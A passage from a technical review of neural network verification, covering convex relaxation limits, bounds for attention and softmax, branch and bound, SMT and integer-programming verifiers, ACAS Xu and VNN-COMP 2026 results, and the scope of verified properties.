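The pre-activation lies between −1 and 1, so the upper line is (x1 − x2)/2 + 1/2. Adding x2 gives (x1 + x2)/2 + 1/2, which can reach 1.5. A relaxation that also takes x2 into account includes the inequality ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, which gives the exact maximum of 1. No other ReLU network that computes this function would make the triangle relaxation exact.

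Joint relaxations have a barrier of their own. Mao and colleagues demonstrate it with two hidden units that receive inputs between −1 and 1:

u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5x2 − 0.5)

u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.5)

The sum of the two units is at most 1 when both are on, but either can reach 2 when the other is off. The possible values of (u1, u2) form a triangle near the origin with a line segment extending along each axis, to (2, 0) and (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both of these endpoints also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), which the network cannot produce. If the following layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, the true minimum is 1, but the value at (1, 1) is 0, so even the best joint convex relaxation of each layer cannot give a lower bound above 0.

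The problem does not arise in the two-unit example because y is an affine function of the activations, and an affine function has the same maximum on a set as on the smallest convex set containing it. With another nonlinear layer, the output can reach its minimum or maximum at a point that the relaxation added. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 multiplies the resulting error in the bound by 1,000, so the error has no general limit.

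Relaxing several successive layers together does not solve the problem in general. Inserting enough layers that merely copy their inputs between the two halves of the network can ensure that no group of layers relaxed together spans both halves. Mao and colleagues prove that this prevents exact bounds for any relaxation that covers at most a fixed fraction of the layers at once, however close that fraction is to 1. They call this result the universal convex barrier. The bounds become exact again if the verifier divides the inputs into enough pieces, as in branch and bound, that each piece remains convex at every layer. Some equivalent network also has exact layer-by-layer bounds, but the general method for constructing it requires knowing the exact output range in advance.

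### Keeping the shape of a ball

Some properties limit the total Euclidean size of a change instead of the change in each pixel, so the allowed inputs form a ball. The corners of the box around a ball in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times as far for a 784-pixel image. Semidefinite programs, which use constraints on whole matrices of variables, can represent the ball much better, but according to Chiu and colleagues they remain impractical for networks with more than about 10,000 units. Methods based on linear bounds can handle networks with millions of units.

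An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, combined the two by intersecting the box with an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes. But multiplying by a weight matrix usually tilts the ellipsoid, and enclosing it in a new axis-aligned one can greatly widen the region in the tilted ellipsoid's narrow directions. Chiu and colleagues' new method keeps the tilted ellipsoid, optimises the slopes for it, and replaces the computationally demanding matrix constraint with a simpler condition that still guarantees a valid bound. They report that certified accuracy rose by 17% to 57.5% over the best previous methods on five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained without special limits on their sensitivity.

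### Products and softmax in attention

Attention adds two operations that lines through a ReLU cannot handle. To compute a score, the network multiplies activations by one another, and a verifier knows each factor only to within an interval. Let q lie between qL and qU, and k between kL and kU. Since q − qL and kU − k are never negative, neither is their product, and rearranging gives an upper bound:

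qk ≤ kU·q + qL·k − qL·kU

The right-hand side is affine in q and k, so its graph is a plane and CROWN can propagate it. Swapping the roles of the limits gives a second upper plane, and a similar argument gives two lower planes.

If both factors, q and k, lie between −1 and 1, the two planes that bound their product from above are q − k + 1 and k − q + 1. At q = 1, k = −1, where the product is −1, the second plane is exact and the first gives 3. At q = −1, k = 1, the two values swap. Using the smaller of the two at every point would give a tighter bound, but that bound is no longer a single plane, and the number of planes would grow exponentially from layer to layer.

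Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, point out that the smaller of two numbers A and B equals A − ReLU(A − B). Replacing this ReLU with its linear lower bound of slope α gives (1 − α)A + αB, a mixture of the planes A and B. The verifier can tune α for every product with the same kind of optimisation as α-CROWN. In earlier work, Shi and colleagues always used plane A, which corresponds to α = 0.

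Liu and colleagues tested this on ten models that classify the sentiment of short texts, with 140 tasks per model. The goal in each task was to find the largest change to one word's numerical representation that a verifier could prove harmless. The optimised version was about as good as the earlier method on models with one transformer layer, and certified changes up to 3.6 times as large on models with six. A simpler version that always picks one of the two planes certified changes up to 1.8 times as large. These are the best cases, and the optimised version did worse than the earlier method on one task. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also interpolates between known planes, and proposes another version that starts from quadratic bounds. It too reports an advantage that grows with depth.

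Softmax then turns the scores into weights that sum to one. If a verifier bounds each weight separately, it loses this constraint. Suppose that three positions hold the values 0, 1 and 2, and each score lies between −1 and 1. Each weight is then between 0.063 and 0.787. With the weights on the values 1 and 2 at their lower limits, the weighted sum would be about 0.19, but the weight on the value 0 would then have to be 0.873, above its upper limit, for the weights to sum to one.

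Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solve this problem exactly for fixed values and any score intervals. If all scores but one stay fixed, the weighted sum either only rises or only falls as that score increases, so the minimum occurs with every score at one end of its interval. With K positions, that leaves 2^K combinations. But the minimum always occurs with the scores for the smallest values at their upper limits and the rest at their lower limits, so only K + 1 cut-off points need checking. In the example, the minimum is 0.32, with the score for the value 0 at its upper limit and the other two at their lower limits.

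No method can give a better lower bound from these values and score intervals alone. A verifier would need information that the intervals don't include, such as how the scores depend on one another or on the values. For example, if changing one pixel raises two scores together, the intervals still allow one to rise while the other falls.

For a small image classifier that tells the digits 0 and 1 apart, replacing CROWN's softmax relaxation with the exact solution raised the share of correctly classified images with a proof from 20.3 to 77.8 percent. Each image was split into 16 tokens, and pixels could change by up to 0.03. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1 to 1.2 percent. On artificial attention problems with 32 or more tokens, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi obtained tighter bounds than an existing softmax relaxation did, but neither method certified any trial. Solving the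 softmax step exactly is therefore far from enough to verify a language model, which has much longer inputs and many more layers.

### Memory and several GPUs

Computing linear bounds also takes a lot of memory. CROWN stores the network's weights and the coefficient matrices it builds during backward substitution, and standard implementations keep all of these on one graphics processor (GPU). For a single hidden layer of 262,144 units with 4,096 inputs, the weights alone take about 4 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from large-model training to split this data across two GPUs.

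Tensor parallelism splits both the weights and the coefficient matrices, so that each GPU does part of every multiplication. For the wide network just described, it cut peak memory from 26,826 megabytes to 13,513 on each GPU. However, it loosens the bounds in deeper networks, because the implementation uses intervals for some of the hidden units to avoid constant communication between the GPUs. On MNIST networks with 256 units per layer, the bounds barely changed with two layers, but changed by up to 5.6 with four and 792 with six. They remained valid, but bounds that loose would rarely be enough to verify a property of the network.

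In the other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, each GPU stores half of the weights and assembles a layer's complete matrix only while using it. The arithmetic stays the same, so the bounds were identical to the last bit. For wide networks, peak memory per GPU fell by 34 to 39 percent, for example from 16,726 to 10,232 megabytes with eight layers of 4,096 units.

These savings disappeared when Vorobyov and Ilyushin combined optimised slopes with branch and bound, because the verifier then stores a separate set of slopes for every case and every output condition it is working on. A six-layer MNIST network had about 1.5 megabytes of weights but 1.5 gigabytes of slopes, so dividing the weights between two GPUs did not reduce peak memory, which rose slightly from 1,537 to 1,541 megabytes. Verifying larger networks this way would require dividing the slopes among the GPUs, which Vorobyov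 and Ilyushin leave to future work.

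## Splitting the problem into cases, and how far current verifiers get

For the two-unit example network, linear bounds show only that y is at most 3, which is too loose to prove that it never exceeds 2.5. The error comes from the ReLUs, because over the whole square either unit may be on or off. On a part of the square where a unit is always on or always off, it needs no relaxation. Branch and bound therefore divides the inputs into cases and bounds each one separately:

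1. Take an open case and bound the output over it. At the start, the only case is the whole input set.
2. If the bound satisfies the property, close the case.
3. Otherwise, run the network on some promising inputs from the case. If one violates the property, stop and report it as a counterexample.
4. If none does, pick an unstable unit and split the case in two, one part where the unit is on and one where it is off. Both become open cases.

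If no open cases remain, the property holds.

In the two-unit example, the verifier first gets the bound of 3 and finds no counterexample, so it splits on x1 + x2. Where x1 + x2 is at most 0, h1 is 0 and y equals h2, whose upper line is (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. This is at most 2 on the square, which closes the case. Where x1 + x2 is at least 0, h1 equals x1 + x2, so

y ≤ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1

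At x1 = x2 = 1 the right-hand side is still 3, so the verifier has to split this half again, on the sign of x1 − x2. If x1 − x2 is at most 0, then y = x1 + x2, and otherwise y = 2x1. Both are at most 2, so three cases prove the property. The network has four linear regions, but the first case covers two of them.

In a larger network, closing a case early can save far more work. If 100 units are unstable and the verifier closes a case after fixing ten of them, it covers up to 2^90 activation patterns at once. In the worst case, it has to fix every unstable unit, which can take up to 2^N cases for N unstable units. Once every unstable unit is fixed, the output is affine in each case and a linear program gives its exact maximum, so branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks. Verifiers choose the next unit heuristically, usually by estimating which split would tighten the bound most.

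### Splitting inputs instead of units

A verifier can also split the range of an input. If it cuts the range of x1 in half, linear bounds give y ≤ 1.33 for x1 between −1 and 0, and y ≤ 2.67 for x1 between 0 and 1. Cutting the second half again gives upper bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, so this method also proves the property with three cases.

Input splitting needs more cases when the property only just holds. With a limit of 2.1 instead of 2.5, it needs six cases. With a limit of exactly 2, it never finishes, because any box that contains the corner (1, 1) has an unstable unit and a bound slightly above 2. Splitting on the units proves all three limits with the same three cases.

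The number of inputs matters even more. Splitting each input's range in half once gives 32 boxes for a network with five inputs, and 2^784 for one that classifies 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier PyRAT splits inputs on small networks and ReLU units on larger ones, while another verifier, CORA, splits both at the same time.

### Split constraints, cuts and clipping

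Fixing a unit's state adds a condition on the input, and a verifier that ignores this condition loses precision. Suppose the verifier needs a lower bound on y in the case where both units of the example are on, so y = 2x1. Over the whole square, the minimum of 2x1 is −2, at x1 = −1, but both units are off there, so those inputs don't belong to the case. A linear program could include the conditions x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0, but solving one for every case is slow.

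β-CROWN, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, builds the conditions into CROWN's backward substitution. Both pre-activations are nonnegative in this case, so subtracting a nonnegative multiple of either one can only lower the result:

y ≥ 2x1 − β1(x1 + x2) − β2(x1 − x2)

With β1 = β2 = 0, the minimum over the square is −2, as before. With β1 = β2 = 1, the right-hand side is zero everywhere, so the bound is 0, which is exact. If a split unit lies in a deeper layer, its β changes a coefficient when the backward substitution reaches that layer. The verifier tunes the βs together with the slopes α, and every nonnegative β gives a valid bound. The verifier α,β-CROWN is named after these two sets of parameters. The calculation is mostly matrix multiplication, so a GPU can bound many cases at once.

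Cutting planes are additional linear inequalities that exclude part of the relaxation without excluding anything the verifier still needs to check. The joint inequality from the last section, h1 + h2 ≤ 2, is one, and adding it proves the example's property without any split. A verifier can also derive cuts from cases it has closed. Let s be 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off. Once the verifier has closed the case in which unit 3 is on and unit 7 is off, any remaining counterexample must satisfy

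s3 + (1 − s7) ≤ 1

This cut can tighten the bounds even in cases where neither unit is fixed yet, because the relaxation lets each s take fractional values and the cut limits which fractions can occur together.

In 2025 the developers of α,β-CROWN added a method called Clip-and-Verify, which discards parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample. The two-unit network gives a simple example. Since y ≤ x1 + 2, an input with y above 2.5 must have x1 above 0.5, so the verifier can ignore the rest of the square. On the remaining strip, both pre-activations lie between −0.5 and 2. The upper lines are now closer to the ReLUs, and they give

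y ≤ 1.6x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4

which proves the property without splitting. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reproduce the developers' claim that clipping can more than halve the problem size and running time in some proofs that a neural controller is stable.

### Constraint solvers and integer programming

Another family of verifiers is based on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a method for deciding whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. The conditions describe the network, an allowed input and an output that violates the property. Any solution is a counterexample, and if no solution exists, the property holds.

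A standard SMT solver treats every ReLU as a choice between two formulas, and may have to try all 2^n combinations for n units. *Reluplex* postpones these choices. It extends the simplex method, which searches for a solution to linear inequalities by repeatedly correcting variables that are out of range. It represents each unit's pre-activation and activation as separate variables, whose values may temporarily violate the ReLU relation.

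Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and we want to know whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. The program starts with all variables at zero. It raises the output to 0.5, then raises the first activation to 0.5 to keep the sum correct. The first pre-activation is still zero, so the program raises it to 0.5 to match, and then raises the input to 0.5. Finally, it sets the second pre-activation to −0.5. The second activation is already zero, as it should be, so the program has found a solution, x = 0.5, without splitting. In the experiments, it split on a unit only after correcting it five times.

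Reluplex also tightens the range of each variable as it goes, which can determine whether a unit is on or off. After splits on about 10 percent of the units, the tightened ranges often determined the state of all the others. If the program reaches a contradiction after eight nested splits and traces it to the fifth, it can undo the last three at once instead of exploring their alternatives.

One test gave each solver up to four hours per question to answer eight simple questions about two aircraft networks. Reluplex answered all eight, taking 2 to 93 seconds on each. Two general SMT solvers answered none, and two others answered two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, answered three within a second each and ran out of time on the rest. According to its logs, it was fast whenever it could avoid splitting the problem into cases.

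Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, keeps this approach but adds bounds computed from the network's layers. NeuralSAT combines layer-by-layer bounds with conflict-driven clause learning, a search method from logic. Its logical part sets units on or off, and the program uses the bounds to check whether a counterexample could exist under those settings. If none could, it records a clause such as "unit 3 is off or unit 7 is on", which rules out the same combination as the cut above, and never tries that combination again.

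Mixed-integer programming represents each unstable unit with a variable s that must be 0 or 1. If the pre-activation z lies between l and u, the activation h has to satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·s, h ≤ z − l(1 − s)

When s = 0, the third condition forces h to be 0. When s = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z. A solver such as Gurobi then runs its own branch and bound on the s variables and solves a linear program for each case. If s may take any value between 0 and 1, the four conditions reduce to the triangle relaxation, so the linear program is usually tighter than CROWN but slower. α,β-CROWN uses integer programming only for smaller networks and gets l and u from α-CROWN.

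### ACAS Xu

The aircraft networks in these experiments belong to ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored the advice for every situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft hardware had enough memory. They then trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each has five inputs and six hidden layers with 300 ReLU units in total. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak (1.5 degrees per second) and strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left and right. The action with the lowest score becomes the advisory.

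Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. To cover the untested inputs as well, *Reluplex* checked ten properties. Property 5, for example, requires a strong right turn if the intruder is near and approaching from the left. The results were mixed:

| Property | Networks and result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | proved for 41, unfinished for 4 | 2.7 hours per proof on average |
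| 2 | proved for 1, violated by 35 | 39 minutes per counterexample on average |
| 3 | proved for 42 | 11 minutes each on average |
| 4 | proved for 42 | 5 minutes each on average |
| 5 | proved for 1 | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | proved for 1 | 50 hours |
| 7 | unfinished for 1 | – |
| 8 | violated by 1 | 11 hours |
| 9 | proved for 1 | 28 hours |
| 10 | proved for 1 | 5.5 hours |

Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. The 35 violations the verifier found exposed a problem with the property rather than the networks. The researchers later judged them acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, which may have been a turn.

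The proofs needed far fewer cases than you would expect from the number of units. For property 1, Reluplex nested its splits 47 deep on average, which would allow 2^47 cases, or about 140 trillion, but it made about 37,000 splits per network.

The annual verification competition still uses these networks. It checks the first four properties on all 45 networks and each of the other six on one network, for a total of 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds each. In 2026, three tools (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck) solved all 186. The published results appear to follow the order of the properties. If so, PyRAT proved property 1 in under 3 seconds for every network and property 6 in about 10 seconds, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample to property 7, which Reluplex could not settle, in 0.4 seconds. Part of this gain comes from hardware, since the three tools ran on machines with a GPU.

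### The 2026 competition

Researchers propose benchmarks for the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), and the organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Teams can choose a machine with or without a GPU. A benchmark is a group of related instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. It enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

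In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 instances. Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools, of which these were the top nine:

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
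| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1,776 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 2,048 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 1,677 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

α,β-CROWN thus solved 93.8 percent of the instances. This number is not an estimate of how often verification succeeds on networks in general, because people selected the instances for a contest. Nearly a third come from a single benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have only 128 hidden units. Without it, the share falls to 90.9 percent. The team behind α,β-CROWN also proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, in one case together with other researchers, and not every tool entered every benchmark. Bright, for instance, entered only 11.

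SuperSimple is a basic tool that Konstantin Kaulen wrote as a baseline. It searches for a counterexample with a gradient-based attack, then tries to prove the property with CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without splitting if neither works. It solved 46 percent of the instances, or 32 percent excluding safeNLP. It found 85 percent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27 percent as many proofs, so branch and bound contributed mainly to the proofs. A simple attack was enough for most of the properties that turned out to be false.

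Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, mostly using Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines several existing methods, including zonotopes, optimised slopes and integer programming, with a GPU-based branch and bound that its developers think may be new. It tied with α,β-CROWN on 13 of the 24 benchmarks and beat it on two, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for Vibecheck. This is good evidence that an AI system can write a competitive verifier under expert direction, although it had the advantage of published algorithms and a public collection of test problems.

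Comparisons with 2025 are limited because that year's regular track had only 16 benchmarks, so the total scores have different maximums. α,β-CROWN came first in both years. PyRAT overtook NeuralSAT, but it had switched from a CPU-only machine to one with a GPU. NeuralSAT solved 89 percent of the safeNLP benchmark in 2026 but scored zero on it because of penalties for incorrect results.

### What makes an instance hard

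The competition's results confirm that a network's size, here its number of parameters (all the weights and biases), is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
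| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 pixel to the whole image | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

α,β-CROWN solved all of the VGG-16 instances, even though that network has about 2,000 times as many parameters as one of the vision transformers. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow changes to only a single pixel, which leaves most of the network's units stable. The image generators also include vision transformers, some far larger than those in the last row, but each property allows only five numbers to vary within small ranges.

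The table exaggerates the contrast somewhat. The CIFAR-100 and vision transformer benchmarks exclude properties that simple linear bounds can prove, so only harder ones remain. They also allow 100 seconds per instance, whereas the VGG-16 benchmark allows 20 minutes on average. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, but no other tool confirmed more than 123. The vision transformer benchmark also leaves out nearly all properties with known counterexamples, so it is not suited to catching false claims of proof.

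The number of unstable units has a more direct effect. The Relusplitter benchmark isolates it by rewriting networks so that they compute the same function with more unstable units. Suppose that a unit's pre-activation z always lies between 1 and 3. The unit is stable and its output is simply z, which is also equal to

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

Both of the new units are unstable. At z = 2, their triangle relaxations each allow an activation of up to 0.5, so the verifier has to consider outputs between 1.5 and 2.5, although the true value is 2. The rewritten network computes the same function, but verifying it may now require two more splits. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances of this benchmark, which include both original and rewritten networks. PyRAT solved 94 and Bright 82.

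A larger input set usually makes more units unstable, as it does in the two-unit example network. The number of inputs also matters, because a verifier with few inputs to handle can divide the input set into small boxes on which most units are stable, but this is impractical with thousands of inputs. Of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN failed to solve, 190 came from five groups of image classifiers with at least 784 inputs. One of these groups was made from networks trained to be easier to verify.

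The search can be short even when many units are unstable. The competition's SAT ReLU networks encode logical formulas of the kind that makes verification NP-complete, and most of their units are unstable. Four tools solved all 100 problems within about 100 seconds each. The formulas have at most 100 variables, so this result doesn't conflict with the theorem about worst-case growth.

The type of nonlinear function also affects how hard a network is to verify. Splitting a ReLU at zero leaves two exact affine pieces. α,β-CROWN can also split the range of a smooth function, such as the exponential in softmax, but each piece is still curved, so further splits reduce the error without eliminating it. In another benchmark, of traffic-sign classifiers, activations can only be −1 or 1, so a tiny change in a pre-activation can flip a unit's output. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the benchmark's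 45 properties, and no tool proved any of the other nine.

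## What a verified property covers and what it leaves out

The designers of a self-driving car would most like to prove that its network detects every pedestrian. Verifiers can settle thousands of other properties, but nobody can write this one down, because no known formula over pixel values defines a pedestrian. Researchers work around this specification gap by choosing a set of inputs that they can write down. The value of a proof depends on how closely that set matches the inputs people care about.

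### Boxes around test images

The inputs covered are usually a small box around each of a set of test images. One benchmark in the annual verification competition is fairly close to the pedestrian example. Ladner and colleagues describe its network as a reduced version of the object detector YOLO, which divides an image into 13 × 13 cells and proposes five rectangles for each. The property holds if, after any allowed change to the image, at least one of these 845 rectangles still identifies the same object with enough confidence. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 instances in 2026. Each proof covers one image and the allowed changes to it, but not another photograph of the same object.

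Such boxes occupy very little of the input space. If each of 784 pixels can change by 0.1 in either direction, the box covers at most 0.2^784 of all possible images, or about 10^−548. This overstates the problem, because nearly all possible images are noise. But a newly written digit will almost always differ from every test image by more than 0.1 in at least one pixel, so the proofs won't cover it.

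A box can also contain inputs that would never occur. In the MetaRoom benchmark, classifiers of indoor objects must give the same answer when a camera moves by a distance such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The camera's position is a single number, but the property lets each of 5,376 pixel values vary independently between its lowest and highest value during the movement. A proof therefore covers all the camera positions and many images that none of them would produce, and a counterexample may be one of those images.

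Local properties are still useful. Anyone can write one from an image, a label and a maximum change, and research groups that use the same properties can compare their tools directly. Checking these properties also reveals faults in networks meant for real tasks. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor data. Some of the properties let between 2 and 16 readings near a test point change by 5 to 40 percent. Seven tools settled all 62 instances and found counterexamples to 17, which engineers can examine one by one. If the test points are a random sample, the share that have a proof estimates how often a proof would succeed on new inputs from the same source.

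### Boxes in a space of sentences

Words don't vary by small numerical amounts, so verifying a text classifier requires another way to define nearby inputs. The safeNLP benchmark uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent sentences. One of its two classifiers recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, a question that EU law requires chatbots to answer honestly. The other handles medical queries.

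For each sentence that the classifier should recognise, the benchmark uses variants with changed characters or words, as well as rephrasings of the whole sentence by the language model Vicuna. Another model, Sentence-BERT, supplies the embeddings of all these variants. The property requires the classifier to give the right answer at every point in the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains those embeddings.

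Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and two variants of a sentence were at (0.2, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.1). The box would run from 0.2 to 0.4 in one direction and from 0.1 to 0.5 in the other. It would include (0.4, 0.5), which might match no sentence, or one with a different meaning. A third variant at (0.45, 0.3) would fall outside the box, so the proof would not cover it.

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 instances, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. Each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, so it shows a fault in the classifier but not necessarily a sentence that a user could type. A proof covers new wordings only if Sentence-BERT places them inside the box, and nobody has verified that it does.

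### Sets produced by another network

A generative network can produce realistic changes to an image that can't be described well by setting a separate range for each pixel. In the distribution-shift benchmark, a generator takes an image of a handwritten digit and a few numbers that control how far to slant it. The benchmark joins the generator and a digit classifier into one network. The input set is a small region of the control numbers, and the property requires the classifier to recognise every image that the generator makes from them. Six tools settled all 72 instances, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for 8. A proof applies to real slanted handwriting only if the generator can produce images like it.

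In another benchmark, a generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a given distance, and a second network, trained together with the generator, estimates the distance from the picture. The property requires the estimate to stay close to the requested distance, so a proof establishes that the two networks agree. If the generator draws every vehicle too close and the second network overestimates distances by the same amount, the property still holds. α,β-CROWN proved the property for 8 of the 21 instances and found counterexamples for 12.

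### Robustness over a whole input space

Global robustness applies to every input instead of a list of test points. The obvious definition requires any two inputs within a distance ε of each other to get the same answer, but only a network that gives every input the same answer can satisfy it. Suppose the two-unit example network, with y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), answers "high" when y exceeds 1 and "low" otherwise. At x2 = 0, the answer is "low" for x1 = 0.499 and "high" for x1 = 0.501. However small ε is, every boundary between two answers has inputs on opposite sides that are within ε of each other.

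Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, avoid this problem by taking the network's confidence into account. Confidence here is the largest of the probabilities that softmax computes from the network's scores. They study two definitions, each with a confidence threshold τ:

- Asymmetric: if the network classifies an input with confidence above τ, every input within ε of it gets the same class.
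- Symmetric: if the network classifies two inputs within ε of each other, both with confidence above τ, they get the same class.

One of their examples has a single input x and two classes, with scores x and 0. The confidence exceeds 75 percent when x is above about 1.1 or below about −1.1. Suppose the confidence threshold τ is 0.75 and the distance ε is 1.5. The network puts x = 1.1 in the first class with just over 75 percent confidence and x = −0.4 in the second with 60 percent. These inputs are 1.5 apart, which violates the asymmetric definition because only one of them has to be above the threshold. The symmetric definition holds, because confident inputs from different classes are at least about 2.2 apart, and it is enough for a system that sends every answer with confidence below τ to a person.

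Neither definition requires the confident answers to be correct, and a network whose confidence never exceeds τ satisfies both. A proof is therefore informative only if the network is often confident and usually correct when it is.

Verifying either definition means comparing two runs of the same network. If each input of the two-unit example lies between −1 and 1, zonotopes bound y between −1 and 3, so bounding each run separately shows only that the two outputs differ by at most 4. But if each input differs by at most 0.1 between the runs, each pre-activation differs by at most 0.2. A ReLU never increases a difference, so y differs by at most 0.4, although the true maximum is 0.2. Athavale and colleagues' tool, TwoSafe, bounds the difference layer by layer in this way, alongside the two runs.

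The two runs have to start from different inputs that stay close together. For an input between −1 and 1 and ε = 0.1, TwoSafe represents its values in the two runs as

x = 0.95e0 + 0.05e1

x′ = 0.95e0 + 0.05e2

where e0, e1 and e2 each range from −1 to 1. The shared term e0 moves both values together, while e1 and e2 move them separately, by at most 0.1 relative to each other. The formulas cover every allowed pair and no others. If the bounds are too loose, TwoSafe splits the range of one of these terms. Simply cutting the input range at zero and giving both runs the same half would miss pairs such as −0.01 and 0.01.

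Earlier verifiers for this kind of global robustness handled networks of up to 15 ReLU units. Athavale and colleagues tested TwoSafe on larger ones, with thresholds from 0.6 to 0.99 and a limit of two hours per proof:

| Network | Inputs | ReLU units | ε | Lowest τ proved, asymmetric | Lowest τ proved, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classifier from CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
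| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Activity recognition from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Activity recognition from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

A higher threshold leaves fewer inputs to check. The asymmetric proof for ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision avoidance system, took 6,742 seconds at τ = 0.7 and 182 seconds at 0.99. It covers part of the network's input space, because three of the five inputs could vary only within narrow ranges. The activity network's proof covers its whole normalised input space, but the network was trained with a penalty on the weights that is known to help verification. The allowed changes are also very small, at 0.001 or 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1.

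A property that covers the whole input space also covers meaningless inputs. TwoSafe found a counterexample to the symmetric definition for the activity network at ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.6, but it might be a combination of 561 readings that no sensor would produce.

### Certificates for controllers

Some controllers have inputs that people can describe completely. The state of a simple vehicle, for example, might consist of its position, speed and heading, each within known limits, and every combination is meaningful. Researchers can then train a second network, called a neural certificate, to mark some states as safe, and try to prove two conditions over all states. Every state marked safe must satisfy the safety requirement, and from every such state the controller's next step must lead to a state that is also marked safe. If both conditions hold, a system that starts in a marked state stays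 safe forever, even though the verifier only checks a single step.

For example, suppose a state x should stay between −1 and 1 and the controller halves it at every step. The certificate can be |x| − 1, which a network can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1. States where this value is negative or zero are marked safe. Every marked state lies between −1 and 1, and halving it gives another marked state.

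The competition's cersyve benchmark contains 12 certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. α,β-CROWN proved six of them correct and found counterexamples to the other six. Each network includes the controller and the equations of motion, so a proof applies to a real machine only to the extent that those equations describe the machine.

Another benchmark concerns the stability of a quadrotor drone that moves in two dimensions. Its proofs use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step until the drone reaches its target. The equations of motion are a small ReLU network that approximates the drone's behaviour. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 instances and proved stability in 68. These proofs apply to the approximation, and extending them to the drone would also require a bound on the approximation error.

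If a controller uses a camera, an image generator can stand in for the camera during verification. In one benchmark, a controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and the generator produces an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings. The verifier then has only four inputs to consider, but the proof depends on how well the generator imitates the camera.

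### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, while computers round. This network shows how far the two can diverge:

ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

In exact arithmetic, the output equals x for every x between 0 and 1, so a verifier could prove that the output is at least 0.5 whenever x is. In the common 32-bit format, however, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218, so the sum rounds back to 16,777,216 and the output is always 0. The running network therefore violates the property for every x from 0.5 to 1.

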